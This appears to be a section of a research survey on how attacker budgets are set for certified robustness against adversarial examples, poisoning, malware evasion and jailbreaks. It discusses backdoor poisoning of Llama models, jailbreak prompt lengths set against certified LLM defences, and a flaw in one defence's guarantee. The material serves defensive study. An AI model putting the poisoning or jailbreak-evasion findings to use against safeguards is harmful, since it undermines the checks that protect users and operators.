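*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses "cost" differently, to mean how much each kind of error, such as accepting malware as harmless, harms the model's owner. The attacker's budget in its certificates is still an L-infinity radius.

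### Computing effort

Two attackers who use the same number of poisoned examples may have put very different amounts of work into choosing them. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model through fine-tuning. Within each comparison, they varied which poisoned examples they used but kept the number fixed. Success rates ranged from 3 to 80 percent.

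An attacker's effort can be counted in complete training runs, each of which tests one candidate set of poisoned examples. In one setting with four poisoned examples, randomly chosen sets succeeded 4 percent of the time on average. The best of 1,500 random sets reached 39 percent, and a guided search with the same number of runs reached 72 percent. A developer who tests a model only against randomly chosen poison can therefore badly underestimate the danger. A certificate for four examples would cover every possible set of four.

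Computing effort is a poor unit for the certificate itself. On a model with 360 million parameters, a training run took about a minute, and an attacker could reach a success rate of 68 percent with about 370 runs, or about six hours of computing. An attacker may also be able to search on one model and attack another. For two of the three backdoors, sets selected on the Llama model did better than random selection on six of nine other models, and for the third they did better on four. Future search methods may need fewer runs. A defender who accepted a limit on training runs would also give up the protection that an ordinary certificate provides against attackers with unlimited computing power.

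### Limits on several abilities

An attacker who can slightly alter many training images may be able to replace only a few. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* describes such attackers with four limits: the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. For example, a prediction might be certified against either 300 slightly altered images or 100 replaced ones, whereas a certificate that counted only examples could cover no more than 100 of either kind.

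The gain comes from combining random sampling with noise. Each model trains on a small random sample of the data, which leaves out most of the poison, and noise masks small changes in the rest. An earlier method, RAB, adds noise to the whole training set without sampling. If an attacker changes 260 images by an L2 distance of 1 each, the whole training set changes by √260, or about 16. Noise strong enough to hide such a change would ruin the model. A random sample of 100 images out of 13,000 would contain about two of the changed images, so the sample would change by only √2, or about 1.4.

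On MNIST, limiting each image's change to an L2 distance of 1 makes the certificates substantially larger. At a distance of 2, they are nearly the same as against an attacker who can replace whole images. A distance of 2 amounts to only four pixels turned from black to white, while a backdoor trigger of three by three white pixels on a black background has a distance of 3. The limit therefore adds little protection against even a simple visible trigger. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain sampling only for tasks with two classes.

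*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines two limits on attacks against models that learn new classes from a few labelled images, here ten for each of five classes. The basic method, LeFCert, limits only the number of poisoned images and certifies no predictions once five images are poisoned. A variant that also limits the change to each image to an L2 distance of 0.1 still certifies 48 percent of predictions on the photo dataset Tiered-ImageNet against seven poisoned images. But on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, even brightening a whole photograph by one step changes it by about 15 times that distance. An attacker who can supply their own images has no reason to stay within the limit.

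An extra limit is more useful when it restricts something scarce. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) classifies the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. In one experiment, the attacker can delete links only at a certain number of nodes, and at most 16 at each. Allowing more deletions in total eventually stops reducing the share of certified predictions, because the attacker runs out of nodes. On a social network, the nodes would be accounts and the links friendships. If the provider makes accounts hard to obtain, the budget can be meaningful even without a limit on the number of deleted friendships.

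### One budget for all predictions

Certified accuracy usually treats each test input separately, as if the attacker had his whole budget for each prediction. This is correct when he alters each input separately. In a poisoning attack, however, he changes the training data once, and all the predictions depend on that change. Likewise, when a model labels every node in a graph, all the labels depend on the same change to the graph. A collective certificate instead counts how many predictions survive a single attack.

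Suppose an attacker can make three changes to the data, and predictions A and B are each certified against one change to the part they depend on, but not against two. Taken separately, neither is certified against three changes. But if A and B depend on separate parts of the data, the attacker needs at least two changes in each part, or four in total, to overturn both, so at least one prediction will hold. The ordinary count of certified predictions is therefore zero out of two, while the collective count is one out of two.

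The collective count also falls to zero with a budget of four. It is zero even with a budget of three if A and B depend on the same part of the data, because the same two changes might overturn both.

Schuchardt and colleagues solve this allocation problem for whole graphs. Each of their models labels a node using only the nodes within two links of it, so an attacker has to spread his changes to overturn many labels. On Citeseer, a graph of 2,110 papers, the average certified radius rose from about 7 deleted attributes to 352. This is an average over budgets for the whole graph, each weighted by the share of labels certified at that budget, so it does not mean that a typical paper's label survives 352 deletions aimed at it. The method loses its advantage if the attacker can add links freely, because he can then bring any node close to any other.

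Lai and colleagues apply the same idea to poisoned images in a variant called LeFCert-C. It tries every way of dividing the poisoned images among the five classes, counts the predictions that lose their certificates under each division, and reports the worst case. The share of correct and certified predictions rose from 71 to 85 percent on Tiered-ImageNet with four poisoned images, and from 15 to 31 percent on a citation graph. With five poisoned examples, it was zero under either way of counting. For each class, the classifier measures the distances from the test input to the ten labelled examples and ignores the four largest and four smallest, so a fifth poisoned example can get past this filter.

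Both ways of counting assume the same attacker with the same budget, so the improvement comes only from counting more accurately. A collective certificate is useful to a bank that worries about the total number of misread cheques, but it does not identify which predictions will survive. A dishonest contractor who wants one particular cheque misread can use the entire budget on it, so the bank still needs an ordinary certificate for that cheque.

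## Do real attacks stay within the budgets that defences certify?

Researchers build most published attacks themselves to find out what is possible. Far fewer studies examine attacks that criminals or other outsiders carried out against working systems, and those studies mostly describe changes much larger than any certificate covers.

### Malware

Malware detectors read a program file as a sequence of bytes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies such a detector against a budget measured in edits, meaning bytes that the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Counting edits suits files better than comparing them position by position, because one byte inserted near the start shifts all the later ones, and nearly the whole file would then count as changed.

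The defence is a form of randomized smoothing that uses deletions as its noise. Each copy of the file loses each byte with a probability of 99.5 percent. If an attacker inserts or replaces r bytes, a share 0.995^r of the copies lose all of them, so his changes have no effect on those copies. If every copy of the original file is classified as malicious, the altered file keeps its majority as long as 0.995^r is at least one half, which allows r to be at most 138.

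The median certified radius on the test files was 137 bytes, about 0.06 percent of the file. That is close to the largest radius the method can certify at that deletion rate, so the vote was nearly unanimous on a typical file and better training could add almost nothing. Deleting more bytes raises this limit but leaves less of the file to classify. With 99.9 percent of bytes deleted, the median radius rose to 688 bytes and accuracy fell from 96.5 to 83.7 percent.

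Huang and colleagues also tried requiring fewer votes to label a file malicious. This enlarges the certificates of malicious files and shrinks those of harmless ones. The tradeoff is sensible because few attackers want a harmless file flagged. In the most favourable setting, the median radius was 582 bytes for malicious files and one byte for harmless files, and error rates barely changed.

To compare these budgets with attacks, Huang and colleagues ran five evasion attacks published by other researchers on 500 malicious files from the Sleipnir2 dataset and 100 from the VTFeed dataset. The smoothed detector in this test deleted only 97 percent of bytes, so its median certified radius was 22 bytes. The table gives the median number of bytes each attack changed and the percentage of files it got past the detector, without and with smoothing. The attacks that moved code or overwrote gaps used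 full knowledge of the detector, and the others used only its outputs.

| Researchers' attack | Bytes changed | Sleipnir2, without → with | VTFeed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit header fields | 17 | 0.6 → 0 | 1.0 → 0 |
| Edit unused header bytes | 58 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Move code within the file | 17,200 | 73.8 → 56.7 | 94.1 → 74.5 |
| Overwrite unused gaps | 34,700 | 57.9 → 85.3 | 96.0 → 43.9 |
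| Append parts of harmless files | 2,100,000 | 99.2 → 54.1 | 76.2 → 100 |

A 137-byte certificate would cover the typical header edit, but header edits rarely worked, even against the undefended detector. The attacks that worked changed at least 17,200 bytes, which is more than 120 times the median certificate and about 30 times the most favourable one. Smoothing made some of these attacks less successful and others more successful.

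An attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing succeeds less often. Huang and colleagues prepared attacks against the undefended detector and then tried them on the smoothed one. For all but one attack, at most 3 percent of files evaded detection. The exception, which appended parts of harmless files, still worked on nearly every file.

These byte counts may exaggerate the gap, because Huang and colleagues set no limit on the number of edits, and an attack designed to make fewer might still succeed. Even small edits can defeat some older defences. Many security companies use YARA, a tool that recognises known malware by short patterns. In a sample of files, 83 percent of the matches from one set of YARA rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules without exceeding the certified budget.

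None of this measures what malware authors do. They commonly use packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that it shares few bytes with the original. A packed file probably exceeds the budget by thousands of byte edits.

### Images in the wild

The evidence on images is better, because two groups of researchers have searched for altered images that criminals were using.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined the logs of a security company's phishing detector, which checks whether a web page imitates the look of a well-known brand. (A gradient measures how each pixel affects the model's answer, and most research attacks rely on it.) The study covered the 40 sites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages, which went to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600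 of these to find 100 that someone might have altered to confuse the detector.

The alterations were simple and easy to see. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name, and 13 had no logo. All standard perturbation radii are far too small to cover these changes. Replacing a black logo of 50 by 50 pixels with white changes 7,500 values by the maximum amount, which is an L2 change of about 87, while the largest radius at which Cohen and colleagues report ImageNet results is 3.

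However, the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure how to classify. A page with a subtle change that made the detector accept it with high confidence would never have reached the analysts, and subtle changes are the kind that certificates address. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from a picture how it was made.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, avoided part of this problem by building their own detector. They collected 4,042,698 images from popular posts on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese social networks that ban pornography. Their tool looked for images with text or a QR code, then searched the parts that showed people for explicit content. It found 4,353 pornographic adverts that had escaped at least one of four widely used detectors, or about one image in 930. More than a third escaped all four.

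The changes were obvious here too. The advertisers had added noise to 49 percent of these images, covered parts of 35 percent, rotated 25 percent and blurred 19 percent, often combining several techniques. Yuan and colleagues tested similar distortions on 250 ordinary pornographic images. Their weakest noise setting had a variance of 0.083 on a 0-to-1 scale, which moves a typical pixel value by about 73 steps out of 255, while the usual L-infinity budget allows eight.

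Yuan and colleagues then searched the images they had collected for nearly invisible changes and found none. To test whether their tool could detect such changes, they made 200 altered images with a standard research attack on one of the four detectors, and the tool caught 196. This makes the negative result fairly convincing, but they had collected only images that escaped all four detectors, and an invisible change tuned to one detector may well fail against the other three.

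Both studies are consistent with the earlier argument by Gilmer and colleagues that attackers seldom need to be subtle. The studies cover phishing and pornographic adverts, where the criminal only needs people to recognise a brand or a body, and provide little evidence about attackers with other aims.

Whether an attack stays within a budget can depend on where the change is measured. In a 2021 contest, contestants had to rewrite the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, four teams got every page past every detector. Because the pages had to look the same, the change measured in pixels would have been zero.

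The contest also suggests that the number of queries, the inputs an attacker submits to see the detector's answers, may be a poor measure of human effort. The winning team made only 320 queries, but two people spent 42 days on the work. The third-place team, a single person, made 608 queries in 12 days. The fourth-place team made 9,982, apparently by automating the work. A budget of 500 queries would have stopped the third- and fourth-place teams, which probably spent the least human effort, but not the winners.

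### Hostile prompts

Some users write prompts to get around the refusals that developers train into language models. For these attacks, the nearest equivalent of a perturbation radius is a number of tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the budget as the number of tokens an attacker may change in the user's part of the prompt, while the operator's instructions stay fixed.

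Hostile prompts in circulation are long. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected them and found an average of 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports an average of 677 tokens for human-written prompts, and 383 for the shortest type. The questions alone averaged 15 tokens, so the added text averaged about 662.

Cheng and colleagues' method takes a vote over many copies of the prompt, each keeping only a random selection of its tokens. As with malware, an altered token has no effect on copies that leave it out. Even if the vote on the original prompt is unanimous, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only while at least half of the copies contain no altered token. For a prompt of 677 tokens, this gives the following limits.

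| Tokens kept in each copy | Largest number of altered tokens tolerated |
|---|---|
| 68 | 6 |
| 7 | 63 |
| 1 | 338 |

No setting can cover 662 altered tokens out of 677. In any case, a copy with a single token would be useless for judging what somebody is asking.

Cheng and colleagues' published condition would permit much larger budgets, but it seems to contain a slip. If the vote on the original is 99 to 1, the condition holds for any attack that leaves slightly more than 1 percent of the copies untouched. Such an attack could affect almost 99 percent of the copies, which is enough to overturn the vote.

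*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a defence that deletes stretches of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left. The operator chooses the maximum length of added text that the certificate covers. If the added text always came at the end, covering 662 tokens would take 663 runs of the filter for each prompt, which is a lot of computation but possible. The paper reports that the method flags more harmless prompts as the maximum length grows, because every extra run is another chance of a false alarm. The number of runs also rises steeply if the added text can be anywhere in the prompt.

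Length is only part of the problem. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested defences on 100 hostile prompts from more than 40 public sources and found that the conditions behind the published guarantees did not hold for these prompts.

Some hostile prompts that researchers generate automatically are much shorter than these averages, and a certificate for a few dozen tokens might cover them. It would then protect better against laboratory attacks than against the prompts that people share.

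### What access do outsiders have?

Carlini and colleagues and Graf and colleagues measured what an attacker could alter in training data, but neither study counted actual attacks. A survey of practitioners adds some evidence on how often the necessary access exists. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues received answers from 271 people who work on AI systems, which they reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024).

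Some respondents reported each form of access that the main research attacks require, but some forms were rare. For example, 6.6 percent said that their training data was open to the public. For 4.7 percent, outsiders could reach both the training data and the finished model's inputs, as a backdoor attack requires. About 35 percent let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model secret, and 4 percent gave access to both the inputs and the model.

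Poisoning research assumes attackers can alter more of the training data than is realistic. Grosse and colleagues cite a review of 16 poisoning papers, in which 13 let the attacker alter between 10 and 30 percent of the training data and the other three allowed more. In the survey, 30 percent of respondents used no public data, and another 20 percent took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. At most 11 percent of respondents took between 10 and 30 percent of their data from public sources, the range that most of the papers study.

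Even these shares are much larger than a realistic budget, because no single attacker controls all the public data. Suppose a fifth of a training set comes from the web, and an attacker controls 0.05 percent of that part, the share that 1,000 dollars would buy in LAION-400M. The attacker would then control 0.01 percent of the whole set, a thousandth of the lowest share in the usual range.

Restricting access to the data does not prevent every attack, though. Of the respondents, 48 percent fine-tune a model that somebody else trained. The supplier of that model, or someone who poisoned its training data, may already have planted a backdoor. A certificate that covers only the fine-tuning examples does not protect against this.

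Of 11 attacks that use only a model's answers, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 29 percent of respondents allow at least 100 queries, including 16 percent who allow any number. Grosse and colleagues point out that only 5 percent set a limit between 100 and 1,000, but that figure overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries works just as well on a system that permits a million.

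These restrictions matter less for certificates than for attacks, because a certificate against altered inputs holds regardless of what the attacker knows or can compute. The assumption that needs evidence is the limit on the size of the change, which the survey did not cover.

The answers also have the usual weaknesses of a voluntary survey. Three quarters of the respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and about a fifth skipped many of the questions on access. Respondents could only report the routes they knew about, so these figures don't include an attacker who has stolen an employee's password.

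An attacker can face several other defences before reaching a model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook blocks spam, drawing on the company's own experience. A spammer who wants to post a forbidden image has to get past four layers. The first blocks automated activity, the second checks for fake or stolen accounts, the third checks for unusual behaviour, and only the fourth examines the image. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and the first layer stops him from submitting thousands of trial images in a short time.

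A perturbation radius describes only the fourth layer. It is far too small for a spammer who is willing to blur or cover a picture, and using it as the budget means assuming he can experiment more freely than he can on Facebook.

### Why there is no overall rate

It would be useful to know how often attackers exceed a given budget, but nobody can calculate this from the existing records.

The most successful attacks go unreported. A company can count the altered images it notices, but if an alteration works and nobody complains, the resulting decision looks like any other correct one in the logs. Companies may also keep quiet about the attacks they do discover.

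Public databases contain only the incidents that somebody chose to report. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These numbers cannot be used to calculate a rate, because the database does not record how many systems were running, how many attacks they faced or how many of those failed. In an earlier survey that Grosse and colleagues cite, practitioners reported cases of poisoning and evasion, but the survey could not establish what share of companies were exposed to them.

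The rate also depends on what one counts. Yuan and colleagues found one evasive advert per 930 images, but one of those adverts was posted 4,171 times from 251 accounts. Counting postings, accounts or criminals would give different rates, and a certificate for a single image gives no basis for choosing among them.

Finally, attackers choose the easiest method that works, so their past behaviour reflects the defences they faced. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said on Twitter that his team did not prioritise research-style attacks because many attacks that were more common already got past detectors. He added that criminals need more resources to build a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable pattern than to compute the best alteration.

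If Berlin is right, subtle attacks are rare because crude ones still succeed. A company that blocks blurred logos and covered pictures should expect its attackers to try something else, and it cannot predict from the old figures how large the new changes will be.

### What can a clean audit prove?

A company can estimate how often attacks on its own system exceed the certified budget by checking a random sample of cases. If the sample contains no such attacks, the company can use a simple calculation to put an upper bound on how common they are.

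Let p be the true share of cases in which an attacker exceeded the budget, and suppose the company checks n independent cases. The chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. Rates for which this chance is below 5 percent are hard to reconcile with a clean result. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is at most about 3/n.

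Suppose the bank checks 600 cheques, chosen at random from those its reader accepted, and finds no forgery beyond the certified budget. The rate of such forgeries is then at most 0.5 percent. That limit still allows up to 5,000 of them in a million accepted cheques. To lower the limit to one in a million, the bank would have to check three million cheques and find none.

The calculation so far assumes that the examiners recognise every forgery they look at. If they recognise one only with probability d, the chance of a clean audit becomes (1 − pd)^n, and the limit rises to

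3/(nd).

If examiners catch half of the forgeries, an audit of 600 cheques can support a limit of 1 percent. If they catch only one in 200, the limit is 100 percent and the audit proves nothing. The bank can estimate d by adding its own forgeries to the sample, much as Yuan and colleagues tested their tool on 200 images they had made themselves. The estimate is reliable only for forgeries that resemble the ones the bank added.

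The cases also have to be independent. Among 4,353 adverts, Yuan and colleagues found no nearly invisible change that escaped all four detectors. With d = 0.98 from their test, the rule would put the upper limit for such changes at 0.07 percent of evasive adverts. But 1,325 of the adverts belonged to a single campaign, and 1,238 of those were variants of the same picture. The researchers identified 19 campaigns with more than ten adverts each. If each campaign counts as one case, the limit rises to about 15 percent of campaigns, instead of images.

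Whether a poisoning attack stays within budget often depends on whether the number of dishonest people exceeds a fixed limit. For example, when the bank with 300 contractors used partition voting, half of its predictions withstood one dishonest contractor but not two, so the bank needs evidence that at most one of the 300 is dishonest.

Suppose that it investigates a random selection of the contractors and finds nobody dishonest. If two of the 300 were dishonest, the chance that both were outside a selection of 233 is

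(67 × 66) / (300 × 299) = 0.049.

The bank therefore has to investigate 233 contractors, more than three quarters of them, before a clean result supports its budget with 95 percent confidence. A sample of 150 would still leave a 25 percent chance of missing both.

Imperfect investigations make this harder. Even if the bank investigates all 300 contractors, each investigation must have at least a 78 percent chance of exposing a dishonest one to keep the chance that two both escape at or below 5 percent. This figure assumes that the two escape independently, but contractors who conspire may well cover for each other.

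## Should a budget describe the likely attacker or the strongest possible one?

Records of past attacks rarely show how much an attacker can do, so whoever deploys a model has to decide which attacker to plan for. They can set the budget at the most any attacker could manage, or set it at what attackers of this system will probably do and accept some risk from stronger ones.

### The case for the strongest attacker

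Attackers respond to defences. Cullen and colleagues recount how early defences against altered inputs were defeated one after another. Training on altered inputs stopped attacks that changed an input in a single step, so researchers built attacks that worked in many small steps. Defensive distillation was meant to stop those, and others then attacked it too. An attacker needs only one route that the defence leaves open. A budget based on past attacks describes what attackers did against earlier defences.

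Records also tend to miss the best attackers. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how to prevent the theft of a leading AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. According to the report, most intrusions by capable, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. An estimate based only on detected attacks will therefore be too low, especially for the attackers who can do the most harm.

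A guarantee based on the strongest possible attack also remains valid if the attacker's plans change. Suppose an attacker could alter 1,000 training examples but has so far altered only 50. A certificate for 100 protects the model only until he decides to alter more than that, which he can do without warning, while a certificate for 1,000 still holds. The defender doesn't need to know how often attacks happen either, which is usually unknown.

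### The case for the likely attacker

Nobody can plan for an attacker without limits. Someone who can replace all the training data, for instance, decides what the model learns. Even a worst-case budget must therefore set some limit, and choosing that limit takes evidence about real attackers. Supporters of worst-case budgets still need this evidence, though they can be more cautious about it.

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) object to the usual approach in game theory, the mathematical study of conflict, which assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging move. They call its solutions "pessimistic and expensive" because many opponents are less ruthless and calculating than this approach assumes.

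Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when the price is worth paying. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

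z = p × A.

If the standard model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be right at least 94.05 percent of the time, a loss of no more than 0.95 points. Robust training often lowers accuracy by more than that, and the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points. Raff and colleagues add that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and they advise most companies against it for now.

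That advice depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues themselves give the example of a wrongly approved loan, which an honest customer may repay and a fraudster will have moved abroad. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same comparison gives

z = r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p).

For r = 10, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy without being the worse choice, which is more than Mądry and colleagues' network lost. For r = 100, it can lose up to 48. But the comparison is too favorable to robust models, because that network did far worse on attacked images than on ordinary ones.

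The attack rates are judgements too. Raff and colleagues put the rate of poisoning at about zero for an average company. They also think attacks by someone who knows the whole system are impractical, because such a person has easier options. For example, anyone who can secretly alter a patient's scan could alter the medical record instead. Their reasoning is convincing for many companies, but a poisoning rate near zero is hard to accept for a model trained on the open web, where an attacker can buy lapsed domains cheaply. Raff and colleagues recommend a digital signature on each labelled example, which exposes changes made after collection. They acknowledge that it cannot expose an image that was already poisoned when the developers collected it.

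They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other companies' products. They also expect that attacking models will eventually become the easiest way in, once companies have secured everything else. Today's likely attacker is therefore a poor basis for a budget that has to last.

### Two defences for one cheque reader

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank is choosing between two defences for its cheque reader. With defence A, it is right 90 percent of the time against weak attackers and 20 percent against strong ones. With defence B, the figures are 75 and 60 percent.

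Under the worst-case rule, the bank compares each defence's lowest score, 20 for A and 60 for B, and picks B. The choice doesn't depend on how common strong attackers are. Under the same rule, the bank would also replace A with a defence that scored 21 percent against every attacker, though few banks would want to.

Under the expected-value rule, the bank weights each score by the share of attackers it applies to. If a share q of attackers are strong, A scores 0.90 − 0.70q and B scores 0.75 − 0.15q. The scores are equal when q = 0.15/0.55, or about 27 percent. With 10 percent strong attackers, A scores 83 percent and B scores 73.5 percent, so the bank picks A.

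But the bank measured that 10 percent under its old defence. Once attackers learn that strong attacks beat A four times out of five, more of them will use strong attacks. If half of all attackers do, A's score falls to 55 percent, while B would score 67.5 percent against the same mix.

Even this comparison is unfair to B, which might not have attracted so many strong attackers. Suppose the bank starts with 90 weak attackers and 10 strong ones, each making one attempt. A fails 17 times and B about 26. If A then attracts another 80 strong attackers, it fails 81 times out of 180. If B attracts nobody new, it still fails about 26 times. The bank should compare how often A and B would each fail against the attackers that each would face. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) argues more generally that the probability of an attack has to depend on the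 defender's own decision, and that people often ignore this even at the highest levels of national security.

The example therefore counts against fixed probabilities, but not against expected values as such.

### A separate budget for each class of attacker

A defender can also state what each class of attacker could do and let readers judge which class they face. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) did this for attackers who find a secret key by trying every possibility. Their paper, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated how long different attackers would need to find a 56-bit key, the length used in DES, then the US government's encryption standard.

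| Attacker | Budget | Average time for a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds with custom chips | 75 |

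A 75-bit key has 19 more bits than a 56-bit one, so finding it takes 2^19, or 524,288, times as long. For the agency in the last row, the time rises from 12 seconds to about 70 days, and the cost per key rises from $38 to around $19 million. Blaze and colleagues then assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, so they added about 14 bits to keep data safe for 20 years and recommended keys of at least 90 bits.

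The forecasts were soon tested. According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours in July 1998. It had tried only about a quarter of the keys by then. On average it would have needed about 109 hours, which falls between the 3 hours and the 19 days in the table. That is about 36 times longer than the forecast for custom chips, but the error amounts to only about five bits of key length.

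Microsoft's page also says that keys of at least 64 bits generally give strong protection. That machine would have taken about three years on average to break a 64-bit key. An intelligence agency would have needed 51 minutes, by the 1996 figures. Because the page doesn't specify a class of attacker, "strong protection" could mean either length of time.

Blaze and colleagues could advise everyone to use keys long enough for the strongest attacker, because strong encryption takes hardly more computation than weak encryption. But machine-learning defences usually lose accuracy when they are made to cover a higher class of attacker.

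RAND's report defines five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC). The budget for each class is the most an attacker spends on one operation.

| Class | People | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | several months | $1 million |
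| OC4, standard state operations | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

The experts then judged which of 38 ways to steal a model each class could carry out. Eight were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5. An organisation that plans only for OC3 can leave those eight aside. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same definitions to the theft of research know-how. They added six kinds of attack and asked experts for new ratings.

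These classes describe thieves, but their dollar figures can be converted into some of the budgets in robustness claims. At 25 dollars a phone, the million dollars of OC3 buys 40,000 phones, within the limit of 100,000 that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for Gboard. The ten million of OC4 buys 400,000, well above that limit. An amateur's 1,000 dollars would buy control of about 204,000 images in LAION-400M. Attacker classes can't justify a perturbation radius such as 8/255, however, because someone who uploads a picture can change every pixel at no cost.

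The conversions are also rough. RAND warns that attackers reuse their tools, so an operation may cost them far less than it would someone starting from nothing. A gang that already controls enough hacked phones does not have to buy any. Money is a poor measure of access. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates, although insiders have much less money, because defending against either takes a similar investment. The bank's dishonest contractor belongs there too, and he can falsify 200 labels without spending anything.

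### A probability for every attacker

Adversarial risk analysis replaces the classes with a probability distribution. The defender models the attacker's decision from his point of view and assigns probabilities to the possible values of anything she doesn't know. Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty. The bank may not know whether a given forgery would get past a given reader; what the forger wants, believes and can afford; or how he decides, which may be by calculating his best move or by following a habit.

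Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, turn this into three steps for machine-learning systems:

1. Describe the attacker's goals, what he knows, and which parts of the system he can influence.
2. Simulate many attackers, drawing each one's preferences and beliefs at random, and find the best attack for each against every available defence. The share who choose attack a against defence d is an estimate of p(a | d).
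3. Choose the defence d with the highest value of Σ p(a | d) × u(d, a), summed over all attacks. Here u(d, a) is how good the outcome is for the defender when attack a meets defence d.

Because p(a | d) depends on the defence, the calculation accounts for attackers whom the defence attracts. In the bank example, again with invented numbers, a successful forgery earns $2,000, a weak attack is free, and the cost of a strong attack varies between forgers. Against A, a strong attack raises the chance of success from 10 to 80 percent, which is worth $1,400, so a forger will use it if it costs him less than that. Against B, it raises the chance only from 25 to 40 percent, which is worth $300.

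Suppose the bank believes that the cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $2,800. Then half of the forgers will use strong attacks against A, but only 11 percent will against B. A scores 55 percent and B scores 73, so the bank should choose B. If the range runs up to $7,000, the shares fall to 20 percent for A and 4 percent for B. A then scores 76 percent and B scores 74, so the bank should choose A. The better choice switches from B to A when the top of the range passes about $6,200.

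In an experiment by Rios Insua and colleagues, simulated spammers added one word that is common in legitimate mail but not in spam. An ordinary spam filter's accuracy fell from 88.6 to 76.1 percent, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19 to 50 percent. A filter that took the spammer's likely choices into account was 91.9 percent accurate and missed 18 percent. Because the researchers designed this second filter for this kind of attack, the result is weak evidence about spammers who do something else. The second filter also has no certificate.

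The main objection is that the distribution over the attacker's actions is guesswork. Banks and colleagues concede that these probabilities are the hardest part to obtain. What the attacker does may depend on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Banks and colleagues suggest ending this chain where the defender has no more information and using a distribution there that favours no option over another. They also mention that the game theorists Harsanyi and Myerson criticised the broader approach of assigning probabilities to an opponent's moves.

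The objection is fair, but it also applies to fixed budgets. Someone who relies on a certificate for 100 altered examples is acting as if nobody will alter 101. A distribution at least shows where the guess matters. The bank only needs to know whether the top of the cost range for strong attacks is above or below $6,200, and it can ask a fraud investigator.

Data can replace some of the guessing. Banks and colleagues describe a simple method that adds real observations to a few imaginary ones. If the bank starts with one imaginary weak attack and one imaginary strong one, then sees eight weak ones, it puts the chance that the next is strong at 1 in 10. But the count includes only attacks that the bank noticed, and all of them were aimed at the old defence. *SHERLOC* (2026) investigates how much about an attacker can be inferred from the attacks themselves, and uses the result to train a defence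 against that attacker. This could make the distribution less arbitrary for attackers who have already struck, but a new attacker has left no attacks to infer anything from.

### What to disclose, and when to revise

Readers can check a budget only if its author explains how it was chosen. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to present certificates as limited assurances that apply to a particular threat model, size of change and kind of data. They note that a user learns little from a radius of 2 without knowing how far apart genuine inputs lie. Authors should also give further details, which depend on how they chose the budget.

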